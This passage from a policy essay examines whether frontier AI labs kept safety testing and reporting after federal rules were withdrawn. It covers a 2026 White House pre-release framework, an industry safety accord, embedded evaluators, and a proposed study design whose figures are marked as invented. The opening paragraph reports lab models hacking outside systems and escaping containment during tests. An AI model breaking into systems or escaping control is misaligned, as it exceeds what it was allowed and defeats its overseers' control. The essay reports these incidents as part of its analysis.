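But the pauses came late. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. These incidents happened during tests, so the labs had kept testing their models but often hadn't contained them, a problem that counting tests would not have revealed.

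Labs have also let outside evaluators work among their staff. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's, and that it could require narrow redactions to their reports but not veto them. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. No earlier federal rule had required this much. But both announcements followed a White House accord that asked labs to bring in independent evaluators, so the labs may have been responding to pressure rather than following a norm that had survived without it.

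### Washington asks again

After about sixteen months without a general safety rule for frontier labs, the federal government began to make requests of them. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary pre-release framework for labs, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order calls for companies to voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, contrasts this with the administration's earlier hands-off approach.

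Officials finished the framework on time. Its tests and the thresholds that determine which models need a preview are classified, though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). More than five weeks later, the White House still hadn't published the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At a meeting on 4 August, officials told companies that for now they would not ask to test open-weight models, which anybody can download, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026).

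Outsiders, including other labs, therefore can't check whether a lab is following the framework, so a lab that gives up 30 days for a preview has little assurance that its rivals have done the same.

The previews may also not be entirely voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. The government had just used export controls against Anthropic in June, and later that month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to partners whom officials approved one by one. A lab that shares its next model may be following a safety norm or trying to avoid similar treatment.

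Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reports.

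The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the six companies again. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

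The accord is more specific than the 2023 pledges in one respect, because anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by a given date. But it doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find. Wang and colleagues had identified the same flaw in the earlier pledges, which gave the public no way to see whether companies had kept them.

### How much the record can show

Frontier labs kept testing their models for dangerous abilities and cooperating with the government after January 2025. This is enough to reject the prediction that they would stop once federal rules were withdrawn, but the evidence doesn't show whether they continued because of the norms themselves or because of other pressures.

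The order applied to so few models for so short a time that it can hardly have formed a habit. Within weeks of the revocation, labs were also preparing for the EU's duties, and California's followed. Models also became more dangerous. A lab whose system can break into other organisations' computers has reasons to test it that didn't exist in 2024, whatever the law requires. Over the same period, fiercer competition put pressure on labs to test less. The record is broadly consistent with the revocation having weakened testing a little and the growing danger having strengthened it a lot.

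There is even less evidence on whether researchers now care less about safety. By August 2026, more than 1,300 senior staff at the big technology companies had signed an open letter asking the government for tools to slow AI development, according to Gold. The signatories can't have become indifferent, but the letter can't show whether their concern has changed, because nobody had asked them the same question before the revocation.

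The difference between practices is more informative than the overall trend. Testing grew while public reporting weakened, though the order had not required labs to publish anything and competition affected both practices. This is consistent with the expectation that labs will keep practices that help them and drop those that mostly benefit outsiders. However, this is one episode involving a handful of labs, and the government's own preference for secrecy explains part of the pattern.

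### A better test

Researchers could learn much more if Congress overrode the state laws in, say, 2028 without replacing them, because different laws now cover different practices.

| Practice | Rules behind it in 2028 | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | The EU's act, and the state laws as far as a lab's framework promises tests | The EU's act |
| Public safety report at release | The state laws | Nothing |
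| Independent audit | Illinois's law and the September accord | The accord, for the six companies that signed it |

Researchers could then compare practices within the same lab. If managers were cutting corners on all safety practices because AI was advancing faster, testing and public reporting should both decline. If public reporting fell much further than testing, the repeal would be a more likely cause. Researchers could also compare these labs with smaller developers that the state laws never covered, to account for anything that was making public reports less common across the industry. The figures below are invented.

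| | Releases with a public report | Releases with full testing |
|---|---|---|
| Large labs, before and after pre-emption | 95% → 70% | 95% → 90% |
| Smaller developers, before and after | 40% → 35% | 60% → 60% |

At the large labs, reporting fell by 25 points and testing by 5, a difference of 20 points. At the smaller developers, the difference was 5 points. The repeal therefore seems to have reduced reporting by 20 − 5, or 15 points. If the same method had shown that the state laws raised reporting by 45 points when they began, 30 of those points would remain, giving a persistence share of 30/45, or about 0.67.

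Researchers should choose their measures and publish them before anyone knows how a pre-emption will turn out. Otherwise those who expect collapse will pick the practice that fell furthest, and those who trust the labs will count published frameworks. Some useful measures would be:

- the number of days between a model's release and its safety report
- the share of tests promised in a lab's framework whose results appear in that report
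- the number of working days that outside testers had with the model before release
- how often a test result delayed or changed a release
- the strength of each framework's wording, as judged by readers who don't know which version is newer.

Outsiders can collect the first, second and last of these from public documents. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could record the other two, if their contracts let them publish the totals. They could also survey engineers while the law is in force and again a year after it ends, asking what each test is for and whether they would object if a colleague skipped it.

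The timing of any decline would help to identify its cause.

| If labs had kept a practice because | A decline should come |
|---|---|
| They feared a penalty | Within months of the repeal, mainly where no other law applies |
| It was built into their tools | When they redesign the release process or start a new generation of models |
| Their rivals kept it | At several labs in quick succession, after one visibly stops |
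| Their staff believed in it | When those people leave or lose faith in the test |

If the law had crowded out voluntary safety work, practices would fall below their level from before the law, and they would fall furthest at the labs that had done the most voluntarily.

A comparison of a small number of labs can still provide useful evidence. For example, if a law covered four of eight labs, the four largest declines after its repeal would all occur at those four by chance only one time in 70, because there are 70 ways to choose four labs from eight. This calculation assumes that the covered labs were otherwise like the rest, which is false when a law covers only the largest companies. Comparing practices within each lab only partly corrects for this difference.

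Smaller developers may have published reports because the large labs did. If so, they would stop when the large labs stopped, and comparing the two groups would understate the damage. Lawyers at the large labs may also advise them to cut back as soon as a pre-emption bill looks likely to pass, so the "before" measurements should end well ahead of the vote.

Some of those measurements must be made before New York's and Illinois's laws start on 1 January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to observe how quickly labs report incidents without New York's 72-hour limit. The effect of Illinois's audit requirement will be harder to measure, because six companies are hiring auditors under the accord a year before the state requires audits. If those companies kept their auditors after the law was pre-empted, the accord could be the reason. A large developer that didn't sign the accord, such as Microsoft,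 would be a better test of whether audits continue without the law.
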